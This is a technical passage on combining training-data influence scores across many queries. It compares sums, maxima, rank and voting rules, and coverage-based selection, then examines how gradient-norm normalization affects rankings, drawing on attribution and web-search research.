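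*Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* groups 162 subtasks of a vision-language benchmark by the parameter updates they produce, which gives three capabilities that it labels structural grounding, perceptual recognition and symbolic reasoning. It sets δ to 0.01 and divides the budget among the pools in proportion to the average squared size of their examples' gradients over training, which it treats as a measure of difficulty. It then takes the highest-influence examples from each pool.

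The reported overlaps are uneven. The counts add up to about 33,000 examples. A quarter of these are in the pools for both structural grounding and symbolic reasoning, while 96% of the perceptual recognition examples are in no other pool. Assigning each example to only one pool would therefore have greatly affected structural grounding and symbolic reasoning, but hardly affected perceptual recognition.

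The paper also retrained a small model with different divisions of the budget. Drawing every example from one pool gave 75% to 93% of the performance of training on the full dataset, compared with 96% for random selection and 107% for a nearly even division. This is good evidence for spreading the budget over capabilities, but not for the tolerance, which the paper didn't vary.

The rule shares some of the maximum's weaknesses. C enters the addition pool and ranks first there, even though it averages −5.5 on subtraction. The rule also compares a document's scores only with each other, so even a document that helps with nothing enters at least one pool, and the later ranking within each pool has to exclude it.

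### Coverage belongs to the set

Choosing documents by their maximum scores doesn't guarantee a selection with something useful for every query, even though that was the best argument for the maximum. In this example, choosing two documents by their maxima gives B and C, whose scores add up to 15, −7, 4 and −6 on the four queries, so only two totals are positive. Choosing two by their averages gives D and A, whose totals of 5, 5, 5 and 3 are all positive.

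No other rule that scores documents one at a time can guarantee coverage. Suppose a rule ranks document P above document Q, and Q is the only document that helps on query 2. If the collection contains as many copies of P as the budget allows, the copies all get the same score and fill the selection, leaving Q out. This holds for sums, maxima and every rule in between. Normalizing the scores first doesn't help, because the copies still have identical rows. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem in LESS, which gives two duplicates the same high score and in effect assumes that together they help twice as much as one.

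Taking the maximum can come close to covering every query. If the cut-off is 4, the selection contains every document that scores above 4 on any query, so a query can go uncovered only if its best document scores below 4. Coverage then depends on a large enough budget and on the queries having scores of similar size. According to *ICONS* (2025), which selects training data for vision-language models, influence scores are rarely calibrated across tasks in this way.

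Guaranteeing coverage requires a value for the whole set. One option is to take the best score that any document in the set has on each query, count it as zero if it is negative, and add these scores up over the queries. For B and D the best scores are 9, 3, 3 and 1, which total 16, the highest of any pair in the example. B and C total 14. A second copy of B would add nothing to a set that already contains B. Unlike the sum of effects, this value does not count the harm that B does on the other three queries.

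Testing every possible set is impractical, so selection methods usually add one document at a time, choosing whichever raises the set's value most. The method of Dai and colleagues also accounts for its earlier choices. *H-MSAE* (2026) measures coverage of concepts instead of influence on queries, and applies a concave function to each concept's running total, so that repeated coverage adds less each time. With a square root, raising a total from 0 to 9 adds 3, but raising it from 9 to 18 adds only 1.2. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) rewards each new example for covering reference prompts that earlier choices missed, and uses average similarity only after covering them all. It does this because selecting by average similarity may take too many examples of the most common type of prompt.

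A more direct approach, called round robin, takes documents from the top of each query's own list in turn. It worked best in the pilot experiments of *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). Lee and colleagues use it with text similarity instead of influence, to narrow the pool of candidates before the gradient step, which takes more compute. They cycle through the 50 reference problems, adding the closest unchosen candidate for each, until they have three times as many examples as they will finally select.

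Coverage can also conflict with influence. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) chooses a few training examples to explain a single output, and uses a weight to balance the two. At one extreme, the method picks the most influential examples, and at the other it considers only how well the chosen examples represent the rest.

When the goal is to remove knowledge from a model, avoiding duplicates is usually a mistake. If ten documents each explain the same dangerous step, a selection method that rewards coverage will pick one and skip the other nine as redundant. Deleting that one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the step from the rest. Ranking documents by their highest score on any query places all ten near the top, so they can be deleted together.

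## What changes when scores are replaced by ranks or votes?

Sums and maxima both assume that a score of 5 means as much on one query as on another. If query 1 in the four-document example had a gradient 100 times as long, its scores would be 100 times as large, and the sums would be 897 for B, 594 for C, 307 for D and 206 for A. B would move from third place to first, although the documents are the same as before. Rank and vote rules avoid this by using the scores only to put the documents in order for each query. The resulting positions are the same with or without the extra factor of 100:

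| Document | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Sum of positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

### Ways of combining positions

Let rᵢ(d) be document d's position on query i, with 1 for the highest score, and suppose there are m queries and n documents. The mean rank is the average position:

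(1/m) × [r₁(d) + … + rₘ(d)]

The lowest value comes first, so D wins, followed by A, with B and C tied. This is the same order as the Borda count gives, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770. With n candidates, each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero. Here the queries are the voters and the documents are the candidates. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* also sums ranks, but with more voters, because each layer of the network produces a separate ranking for each query. For example, 100 queries and 24 layers would give 2,400 rankings to combine.

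The best rank is a document's highest position on any query, which is the smallest of r₁(d), …, rₘ(d). It is the rank version of the maximum. In the example it does not separate the documents, because each comes first on one query.

Round robin selects the best remaining document for each query in turn, and gives a selection instead of a score. Starting with query 1 gives the order B, D, C, A, while starting with query 4 gives A, B, D, C, so if only two documents can be selected, the starting query affects which two they are. When lists overlap, ten turns per query also select more documents than a best-rank cutoff of 10. For two queries with identical lists, the cutoff selects ten documents and round robin selects twenty. Adding an exact copy of a query leaves every best rank unchanged, but doubles that query's turns in round robin and its weight in a mean rank.

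A simple vote counts the queries on which a document reaches a cut-off c:

votes for d = number of queries with rᵢ(d) ≤ c

If each query votes for its top two documents, D gets 3 votes, A and C get 2 each, and B gets 1. *ICONS* averages the scores within each task, then has the tasks vote. It sets the cut-off to match the share of data to be kept, so to keep 20%, each task votes for every example at or above the 80th percentile of its scores. According to the paper, voting doesn't require scores to be comparable across tasks, and it gave better training results than the alternatives tried.

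Positional votes give more points to higher places:

points for d = sum over queries of max(k + 1 − rᵢ(d), 0)

First place earns k points, second place k − 1, and places below k earn nothing. With k = 2, D has 4 points, A and C have 3, and B has 2. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* aims to remove detrimental examples, so it counts from the bottom and gives the lowest-scoring example k points, where k is the number of examples to remove. This is meant to stop very high or very low positions from dominating the total. The paper reports that its rank and vote rules frequently outperform averaging.

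Reciprocal rank fusion comes from web search. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, gave each document the score

1/(60 + r₁(d)) + … + 1/(60 + rₘ(d))

High places count most, but low ones still add to the score. In the example, the order is D, A, C, B. C ranks just ahead of B because its positions (1, 2, 4, 4) are more uneven than B's (1, 3, 3, 4), and moving from third to second adds more to the score than moving from third to fourth takes away.

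### What positions gain and lose

Ranking removes differences in query scale and also limits the damage from a single bad estimate, since one query can change a document's mean rank by at most (n − 1)/m places. In the earlier comparison of a useful document with a useless one whose scores are twice as noisy, averaging the scores ranks the useful one higher about four times in five. Mean rank does so nearly nine times in ten if both are in a large pool of irrelevant documents with scores as noisy as the useful one's. Best rank lacks this protection because, like the maximum, it depends on one extreme score.

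Replacing scores with positions loses information about how far apart the scores are. On query 4, A scores 2 and D scores 1, so A is one place above D. On query 2, B is also one place above C, but their scores differ by 5.

Replacing scores with positions also removes the zero point that separates helpful documents from harmful ones. Suppose every score on query 2 fell by 10, so that all four documents now harmed it. The positions would stay the same, with one document still in first place. The sums would keep their order too, but they would now be 0 for D, −2 for A, −4 for B and −10 for C, a sign that none of these documents is worth training on.

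The same problem affects votes for removal. A comes last on query 1, so bottom-up positional voting gives it the most points for removal there, even though its score of 2 means that training on it helps. A simple fix is to allow a vote for selection only if the score is positive, and a vote for removal only if it is negative. This restores the distinction between positive and negative scores without giving more weight to queries with large scores.

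### How other documents change the order

B and C have the same mean rank, but adding a document that nobody would choose for training can break the tie either way. A document with scores of 7, −10, −10 and −10 comes between B and C on query 1 and last on the other three. C's positions then sum to 12 and B's still sum to 11, so B ranks higher. If the added document instead scores −10, −10, 0 and −10, it comes just above B on query 3 and last elsewhere. B's positions then sum to 12 and C's to 11, so C ranks higher. The sums of the scores stay at 6 for B and 0 for C in both cases.

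This weakness is an instance of a general result. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings into one collective ranking can meet four modest conditions. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings. It must rank x above y if every voter does. Its order of x and y must depend only on how the voters order those two, and no single voter may always decide the result. Mean rank fails the third condition. The theorem doesn't apply to a sum of raw scores, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences, which rankings don't contain. But the sum then assumes that those sizes are comparable across queries, and ranks were supposed to avoid that assumption.

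In a real corpus, near-duplicates are the most likely cause of trouble. If a thousand versions of one web page rank just above C on query 1, they lower C's rank on that query by a thousand places but may barely change its rank on the others. Removing duplicates, or first narrowing the pool by text similarity, can therefore change the combined order of the remaining documents. A uniform random sample is much safer because it roughly preserves relative positions.

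Ranking each candidate against a fixed reference sample, instead of against the other candidates, avoids the problem. A document's position on a query is then the fraction of reference documents that score higher. Adding candidates doesn't change the positions of existing ones, but using a different reference sample could change the order.

### Majorities and disagreements

Another way to combine rankings is to compare documents in pairs. B scores higher than C on three of the four queries, so it wins that comparison by a majority even though their mean ranks are equal. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet found that majorities can form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x.

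John Kemeny's 1959 solution is to choose the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. The disagreement is the number of queries that rank a pair of documents in the opposite order, summed over all pairs. In the example, the best ranking is D, A, B, C, with 8 disagreements out of a possible 24. The Kemeny ranking puts B above C, reciprocal rank fusion puts C above B, and mean rank ties them.

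With four documents one can check all 24 possible orders, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of documents grows. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, proved that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with only four input rankings, so no known method stays fast as the number of candidates grows. They also gave a feasible substitute that minimizes the total difference in positions and, for complete lists, has at most twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. Their problem, in which a few search engines rank a great many pages, resembles influence aggregation more than an election does.

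The Kemeny ranking also has a statistical justification. Suppose there is one correct order, and each query's ranking is a copy of it in which pairs have been swapped at random, each with a probability below one half. Dwork and colleagues explain that the Kemeny ranking is then the order most likely to have produced the observed rankings. This model is reasonable for fifty rewordings of one question but poor for the 100 river questions, because a consensus would treat their real dependence on different documents as noise.

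### The middle of a large corpus

Mean rank weights every change of place equally, so a move from place 50,000 to 49,600 counts as much as a move from 401 to 1. This makes little sense for a large corpus, where most documents have almost no effect on any given query and estimation errors mainly determine their order. If the scores of 100,000 documents follow a normal distribution, an error of 0.01 standard deviations moves a document in the middle by about 400 places but usually leaves the top document where it is.

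*STRIDE*, which estimates influence from changes in a model's internal activations instead of from gradients, gives an extreme example of tied scores. In its pre-training experiments, the median query had only 53 to 56 training examples with non-zero scores, out of more than a million. The rest all tied at zero, so any order among them would be arbitrary. However, the method is designed to favour sparse scores, so this result partly reflects its assumptions.

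In a second experiment in the paper, the researchers planted copies of 45 benchmark problems in the fine-tuning data and used LoGRA, a gradient-based estimator, to see where each copy ranked for its own problem. For 15 problems, the copy was in the top 0.20%. For another 18, it was around the top 2%, where scores were already close to zero. The remaining 12 copies were in the bottom 0.18%, with large negative scores. Votes for the top of each list would miss those 12, and a mean rank over several queries could place a copy in the middle if it ranked first for some queries and last for others.

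Counting only the top of each query's ranked list removes most of the noise from the middle ranks. Suppose a document is in the top 1,000 of 100,000 on ten queries out of 100 and has a random position on the other 90. Its mean rank is about 45,000. The mean ranks of irrelevant documents center on 50,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,900, so roughly 4,300 of these documents would rank higher by chance. If a document instead gets one vote for each query that places it in the top 1,000, this one gets at least ten. An irrelevant document gets one on average, and its chance of getting at least ten is less than one in ten million.

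Cutting off the lists is a mistake when a document has a weak effect on many queries. A document that lowers the loss on all 100 queries by 0.2 standard deviations has a mean rank about 5,600 places better than the middle, which is nearly twice the standard deviation of mean ranks among irrelevant documents. But it gets only 1.7 votes on average, compared with one for an irrelevant document, and that difference is too small to rely on.

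Someone who stores only the top d documents for each query must also decide what rank to give the others. Giving them all rank d + 1 makes mean rank equivalent to positional voting with k = d. Another option is to rank the missing documents among all those that appear on at least one list. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) do this to combine search results in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, but point out that it only approximates the true ranks. It also makes a document's rank on one query depend on which documents are on the other queries' lists.

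### Ranks and scores in web search

Search engineers have compared these rules much more thoroughly than attribution researchers have, because they can check the results against human judgements of relevance. Cormack and colleagues first used reciprocal rank fusion to combine the output of 30 search configurations. With the constant set to 0, 60 and 500, it scored 0.207, 0.215 and 0.210 on mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, so the exact value hardly mattered. They also compared it with a majority rule and with CombMNZ, which adds up a document's scores and multiplies the total by the number of lists on which the document reaches a cut-off. In seven further tests, reciprocal rank fusion beat the majority rule every time and CombMNZ six times. On one more dataset, CombMNZ did slightly better.

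"Reciprocal Rank Fusion Outperforms Condorcet and Individual Rank Learning Methods" suggests that reciprocal rank fusion beats majority voting because one or two high rankings can greatly improve a document's combined rank, whereas under majority rule many weak preferences can outvote a few strong ones. For the same reason, reciprocal rank fusion can find specialists in an influence matrix, meaning documents that rank high on only a few queries. With 100 queries and 100,000 documents, a document ranked first on one query and 50,000th on the other 99 ties with one ranked about 5,400th on every query. By mean rank, the specialist would be close to the middle of the corpus.

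Bruch and colleagues tested whether discarding the scores makes search results worse. They combined a keyword search with a search based on meaning, using either reciprocal rank fusion or a weighted average of rescaled scores. The weighted average did better on all nine datasets, as measured by NDCG, which gives most credit for putting relevant documents near the top. Its NDCG was 0.454, compared with 0.425 for reciprocal rank fusion, on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and 0.699 compared with 0.675 on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA.

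The comparison was slightly uneven, because they had tuned the weight on three of the datasets but left the constant in reciprocal rank fusion at 60. When they tuned reciprocal rank fusion on the same three datasets, with a separate constant for each search method, it nearly matched the weighted method on MS MARCO, at 0.451, but fell to 0.621 on HotpotQA.

Bruch and colleagues then replaced each rank with a smoothed version, so that a tiny difference in score makes only a tiny difference in rank. This improved the standard form of reciprocal rank fusion on all nine datasets, which is good evidence that the distances between scores contained useful information. It is less clear whether they do in an influence matrix. The study combined two fairly accurate scores for the same question and could tune the weight using relevance judgements. An influence matrix may have hundreds of noisy columns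 for different questions, and retraining is the only comparable check. The results support keeping the scores when the estimator is accurate and the columns can be put on a common scale.

### Best rank in STRIDE's selection test

*STRIDE* uses best rank to select examples from FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks. For each of 66 tasks, an estimator scores 100,000 candidates against the task's test queries. *STRIDE* then fine-tunes a fresh model with half a billion parameters on the 1,000 candidates with the best ranks. It justifies the rule with the usual argument for specialists, that queries in the same task may rely on different training examples.

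The cut-off is very strict. *STRIDE* reports 6,520 FLAN test queries, or about 99 per task. If the queries' ranked lists didn't overlap, roughly the top ten candidates from each, or the top 0.01%, would fill the 1,000 places. The noisy middle of the ranking therefore doesn't affect the selection. Ties matter a little, because as many as 99 candidates can share the same best rank, and the formula doesn't specify which to keep at the cut-off.

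*STRIDE* describes AirRep, an earlier attribution method, as ranking examples by their best position on any test query. But *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), which introduced AirRep, ranks them by their highest score on any query. The two rules agree if the scores have the same distribution on every query. Otherwise, the highest-score rule gives more of the 1,000 places to top examples for queries with larger scores, while the best-position rule weights all queries equally.

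All the estimators in *STRIDE*'s test did about equally well. On a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, random selection scored 42.97, LESS 49.51, *STRIDE* 49.65, AirRep 49.66 and LoGRA 49.94. TF-IDF, which matches words and doesn't estimate influence, scored 49.47. Every method used best rank, so the test can't show whether another rule would have done better. The selection also used the same test queries that later measured performance, so the gains over random selection are probably larger than they would be on new queries.

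## Why do documents with large gradients rank high everywhere, and does normalization cure it?

Replacing scores with ranks puts the queries on an equal footing, but it does much less to equalize the documents. An influence score computed as an inner product of gradients has three factors:

influence of d on q = ‖∇L(d)‖ × ‖∇L(q)‖ × cos(d, q)

The double bars stand for length, so the first factor is the document's gradient norm and the second is the query's. The cosine, which is between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two gradients align. The query's norm multiplies every score in a column of the influence matrix, so it can't change the order of the documents within that column. The document's norm multiplies every score in a row, so if document A's gradient were ten times as long, its four scores would be 20 instead of 2, and it would rank first on every query.

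Adding more queries doesn't help, because the document's norm moves outside the sum:

sum for d = ‖∇L(d)‖ × [‖∇L(q₁)‖ cos(d, q₁) + … + ‖∇L(qₘ)‖ cos(d, qₘ)]

Column standardization, which puts the queries' scores on a common scale, leaves the document's norm in place too.

A modest difference in gradient length can have a large effect at the top of a ranking. Suppose no document in a corpus is relevant, the scores on each query are independent and normally distributed, and 1% of the documents have gradients three times as long as the rest. That 1% will make up about 96% of the top 0.1% on every query. Averaging over more queries shrinks every document's average towards zero by the same factor, so the share stays at 96%. Voting doesn't help either. If a document gets one vote for each query on which it ranks in the top 0.1%, then over 100 queries a document with a long gradient gets nearly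 ten votes on average, while any other document gets about 0.004.

Mean rank does better, because a document can't rank above first however large its score is. Over 100 queries, documents with large gradients still make up about 16% of the top 0.1% by mean rank, sixteen times their share of the corpus. They are also overrepresented at the bottom of each list, so a search for harmful documents will return too many of them.

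### What makes a gradient long

A document's gradient is large when small changes to the parameters would change its loss a lot. This often happens when the model predicts the document poorly, for instance because its label is wrong. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observe in *RelatIF* that the examples with the highest influence scores are often outliers or mislabelled, which makes them poor explanations of a prediction.

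A document's length also affects the size of its gradient, but the effect depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, sum the token gradients and find that long passages tend to have large gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, average them instead. If token gradients are similar in size and point in unrelated directions, summing favours long documents and averaging favours short ones. For example, the summed gradient of a 2,048-token passage would be eight times as large as that of a 32-token passage, while its averaged gradient would be one-eighth as large.

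This pattern fails when a passage repeats one sentence many times and each repetition produces a similar gradient. The sum of the gradients then grows almost in proportion to the number of repetitions, and the average hardly shrinks.

### Why well-learned documents score low

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit is −(1 − p). The slope with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability, and these probabilities add up to 1 − p. As p approaches 1, all the slopes approach zero.

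Yu and colleagues make the dependence explicit by comparing cross-entropy with another loss, the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by a factor:

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

At the logits, the gradient of the negative log-odds has a length between 1 and about 1.41 for any p, so the factor 1 − p accounts for nearly all the effect of confidence there. If a classifier gives a correct label probability 0.98, the factor is 0.02. If it gives a wrong label probability 0.02, the factor is 0.98, which is 49 times as large. The full parameter gradient also depends on how strongly the logits respond to each parameter, so this ratio is only a rough guide to the ratio of document norms.

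As a result, a document the model has learned thoroughly gets low scores on every query, even queries the model can answer only because of that document. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the "low-loss penalty".

One demonstration uses a classifier that separates pictures of frogs from a mixed class of aeroplanes and handwritten zeros. The training set contained 10,000 ordinary pictures and 150 zeros. When the classifier labels a new zero, the 150 training zeros are the obvious documents to credit, because nothing else in the data looks like a zero. Existing estimators consistently failed to rank them near the top. Zeros look so unlike frogs that the model presumably fits them early and has very little loss left on them.

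### Dividing by both norms

The simplest fix is to divide each score by the norms of the document and query gradients, which gives their cosine similarity. In the four-document example, every query gradient has norm 2, so A's score of 2 becomes 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, and D's score of 3 becomes 3/(10 × 2) = 0.15.

| Document | Gradient norm | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Sum of cosines | Sum of raw scores |
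|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

A moves from second to first, and D falls from first to third. This happens because only 7% of the squared length of D's gradient lies along the four query gradients, compared with all of A's. Training on D helps with the queries, but most of the resulting change to the model is unrelated to them.

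The rankings under the other rules change too. A rises from last place to second by highest cosine, behind B. A also overtakes D by mean rank, and D drops into a tie with B. C's sum stays at zero because dividing a row by a positive number can't change the sign of its total or undo a cancellation.

Dividing by the document's gradient norm also removes the difference between adding and averaging over tokens, since dividing a gradient by the number of tokens doesn't change its direction.

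### Relative influence

Barshan and colleagues reached a closely related score, relative influence, from a different starting point, which suggests that the cosine is not just an arbitrary fix. Ordinary influence gives every document the same small increase in training weight and compares the effects on the query. Relative influence instead gives each document as much extra weight as it can have without changing the model by more than a fixed amount, then compares the effects.

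The derivation is short. Extra weight ε on document d moves the best parameters by −ε H⁻¹∇L(d), where H is the Hessian. The loss on the query then falls by ε × I(d, q), where

I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

One way to limit the change is to cap the distance that the parameters move at some value δ. The largest allowed weight is then δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(d)‖. Substituting it for ε and dropping the constant δ gives the first form of relative influence:

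I(d, q) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(d)‖

Another way is to cap how much the losses on the training data change. The extra weight changes the loss on training document i by approximately −ε × ∇L(i)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d). The average of the squares of these changes is

ε² × ∇L(d)ᵀ H⁻¹ F H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where F is the average, over training documents, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. For a model whose predicted probabilities match the data, F is approximately equal to H, so one H⁻¹ cancels. Capping the remaining expression at δ² gives the second form:

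I(d, q) / √(∇L(d)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d))

The two forms can rank documents differently. For example, a model might have two parameters with curvatures of 10 and 1, and a query might have the gradient (1, 0.5). One document has the gradient (10, 0) and another has (0, 1), so their ordinary influences are 1 and 0.5. Each document moves the parameters by one unit per unit of weight, so the first form leaves the scores unchanged. But the first document moves them in the sharply curved direction, where the losses on other documents change more. The second form therefore divides its score by √10, which lowers it to 0.32, and divides the other document's score by 1, which leaves it at 0.5.

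If H is the identity matrix, both forms reduce to dividing by the document's norm. With a real Hessian, the second form is the cosine between the corrected gradients, H^(−1/2)∇L(d) and H^(−1/2)∇L(q), multiplied by the length of the corrected query gradient. This length is the same for every document, so ranking by the cosine alone gives the same order for a single query. Summing scores over queries weights each query's cosine by this length.

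### Normalizing at each checkpoint or layer

Methods that add up scores over training can also give too much weight to early checkpoints (saved copies of the model), where losses are high and gradients are usually longest. TracIn, for example, adds the inner products of the gradients at several checkpoints. Suppose a document and a query each have a gradient of length 10 at an early checkpoint, with a cosine of 0.05, and a gradient of length 0.5 at a late one, with a cosine of 0.9. At equal learning rates, the early checkpoint contributes 5 to the score and the late one 0.225, even though the gradients align far more closely at the late checkpoint.

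The renormalized estimators of Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore divide each gradient by its length before applying the usual formula. In the example, the contributions become 0.05 and 0.9. Influence functions renormalized this way use only the direction of each training gradient. The most effective renormalized estimator in their tests, gradient aggregated similarity, sums cosines over checkpoints.

In the experiment with handwritten zeros, every renormalized estimator beat its original version. The area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when all the zeros rank above everything else, improved by up to 25 times, averaged over 30 trials. In simulated attacks, gradient aggregated similarity often found all the malicious training examples without flagging a clean one. Those attacks suit the method because an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a large effect.

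The same problem occurs across the layers of a network. A cosine over the whole gradient is a weighted average of the per-layer cosines, with more weight on layers with longer gradients. If one layer's gradients are ten times as long as another's for both the document and the query, its cosine gets 100 times the weight. Layer-wise normalization divides each layer's gradient by its own length and averages the resulting cosines. This keeps one layer from dominating the ranking, but it gives a layer as much weight as any other even when its gradient is tiny and mostly noise.

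Chang and colleagues use a finer correction, dividing each entry of the gradient by its typical size over many examples, an estimate that the optimizer already keeps. This stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the inner product. Unlike layer-wise normalization, it applies the same divisors to every document, so a document whose gradient is large across all parameters still has a large gradient afterwards.

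### How much rankings improve

The early evidence comes from classifiers. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) took the training example that each method ranked first for a test input and checked whether it belonged to the class the model had predicted. In a harder test, they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a model to tell those apart. They then checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test input, for instance whether a cat's closest match was another cat.

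On the easier test, the inner product of gradients succeeded 70% of the time on average, and the cosine 99.6%. The inner product's results also varied far more between settings. Influence functions improved from 37% to 78% when normalized in the second of the two ways above.

These tests favour training examples that resemble the test example, but resemblance is a weak proxy for influence. A training picture that looks like the test cat can contribute little to the model's answer, and a mislabelled picture of a dog can change it a great deal. The tests are reasonable for Hanawa and colleagues' purpose, which was to find examples that users would find convincing.

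Chang and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters and 5,415 queries, which were prompts about facts, such as the country in which a college is located. They retrieved ten documents for each query and checked how high the first one that stated the fact ranked. The mean reciprocal rank averages these results over the queries, counting 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on. To test the documents' effect on the model as well as their resemblance to the query, they also took a single training step on each retrieved document, starting from the finished model, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

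They ran this first on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and then on C4, the 365 million web passages the model was trained on. The table shows the effect of adding normalization while keeping the rest of the method unchanged.

| Test | Inner product | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Hanawa and colleagues: same class | 0.701 | 0.996 |
| Hanawa and colleagues: same original class after merging | 0.403 | 0.753 |
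| Chang and colleagues: Wikipedia, mean reciprocal rank | 0.064 | 0.266 |
| Chang and colleagues: Wikipedia, rise in probability | 0.35% | 0.65% |
| Chang and colleagues: C4, mean reciprocal rank | 0.003 | 0.252 |
| Chang and colleagues: C4, rise in probability | 0.04% | 1.95% |

The gain on C4 is much larger, probably because its passages run up to 2,048 tokens and vary more in length than the single sentences in the Wikipedia collection. Without normalization, the search on C4 often returned long, irrelevant passages. On Wikipedia, adding the per-parameter correction to the cosine raised the mean reciprocal rank only from 0.266 to 0.300, so most of the gain there came from dividing out the gradient's overall length.

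Even the full method, TrackStar, returned some bad matches. For a prompt about the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeatedly listed a website's notice about available languages. Normalization can't remove such a passage, because repetition concentrates the gradient in one direction as well as increasing its length.

Comparisons from 2026 isolate the effect of normalization less well. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses cosine influence to avoid overweighting examples with large gradient norms. The paper reports searches for toxic examples in two pools of 10,000 conversations, each containing 66 such examples. LESS, which uses cosines, scored 0.659 and 0.758 on the area under the precision-recall curve. DataInf, which approximates influence functions for small fine-tuning adapters, scored 0.152 and 0.176. The two methods also treat curvature differently,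 so normalization may account for only part of the gap. The gap nearly vanished when the task was to find the source of counterfactual statements, with mean reciprocal ranks of 0.767 for LESS and 0.765 for DataInf.

### Where the cosine fails

Yu and colleagues found a setting where neither the inner product nor the cosine works. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents taught each fact. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured what share of those documents ranked in the top N. Both the inner product and the cosine stayed below 0.35 at every N they tried.

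The factor 1 − p explains this. In a classifier with one label per example, the factor scales the entire gradient, so dividing by the norm removes it. A document's gradient is a sum over many tokens, each with its own probability p, so the factor changes how much each token contributes. That changes the direction of the sum, which normalization leaves as it is.

Suppose a document has two tokens. The first states the fact we want to trace, and the model predicts it with probability 0.99. The second is an unfamiliar name, predicted with probability 0.1. Their log-odds gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query's gradient points along (1, 0). Cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by one minus its probability, so the token the model already predicts well contributes little. The document's gradient is then (0.01, 0.9), and its cosine with the query is 0.01. Under log-odds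 the document's gradient is (1, 1), and the cosine is 0.71.

Yu and colleagues therefore computed document gradients from the log-odds and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a hard case with 50 documents per fact and distractors that copied the wording of the queries, the inner product recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching the loss to the log-odds raised this to 35%, averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Averaging a fixed number of tokens also removes most of the advantage of long or short documents.

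They confirmed part of this by removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining, using an existing benchmark of facts from Wikipedia. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the log-odds version. With both changes, the drop grew from 7% to 23% for the plain inner product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC influence functions. The choice of tokens mattered much less in this test, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

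TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it also multiplies each document's scores by 1 minus the average probability of the document's tokens. This is another factor that scales a document's whole row of scores. The new version only removes this factor, which explains TRAK's result.

Chang and colleagues found evidence against giving confident tokens more weight in general, so the question is unsettled. When they replaced the factor of 1 − p on each token with its average over the document, which leaves confident tokens at nearly full weight relative to the others, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.122 to 0.001. The confident tokens differed between the two studies. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their models until they had learned the invented facts, so the tokens that stated those facts had become easy to predict. In millions of ordinary sentences, most easily predicted tokens are probably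 common words and word endings, which carry little information about any particular fact. Log-odds gradients therefore look promising for tracing what a model learned in fine-tuning, but risky for searching a large pretraining corpus.

### Is a long gradient a real effect?

A serious objection to any kind of normalization is that a document with a long gradient does move the parameters further, at least under plain gradient descent. In the four-document example, one step on D with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the total loss on the queries by 0.10, and the same step on A lowers it by 0.08. Someone who can train on only one of them, with a fixed learning rate, should choose D. The cosine ranks A first because it measures how much a document helps for a given amount of change to the model. Per unit of distance moved, A lowers the total loss by 4 and D by 1.

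A training example with a large gradient can have a large, real effect on the model, as outliers do in linear regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that an outlier's effect has no upper limit. Normalizing its influence score would make the outlier look harmless while the fitted line remained wrong, so the raw score is better for finding errors in the data.

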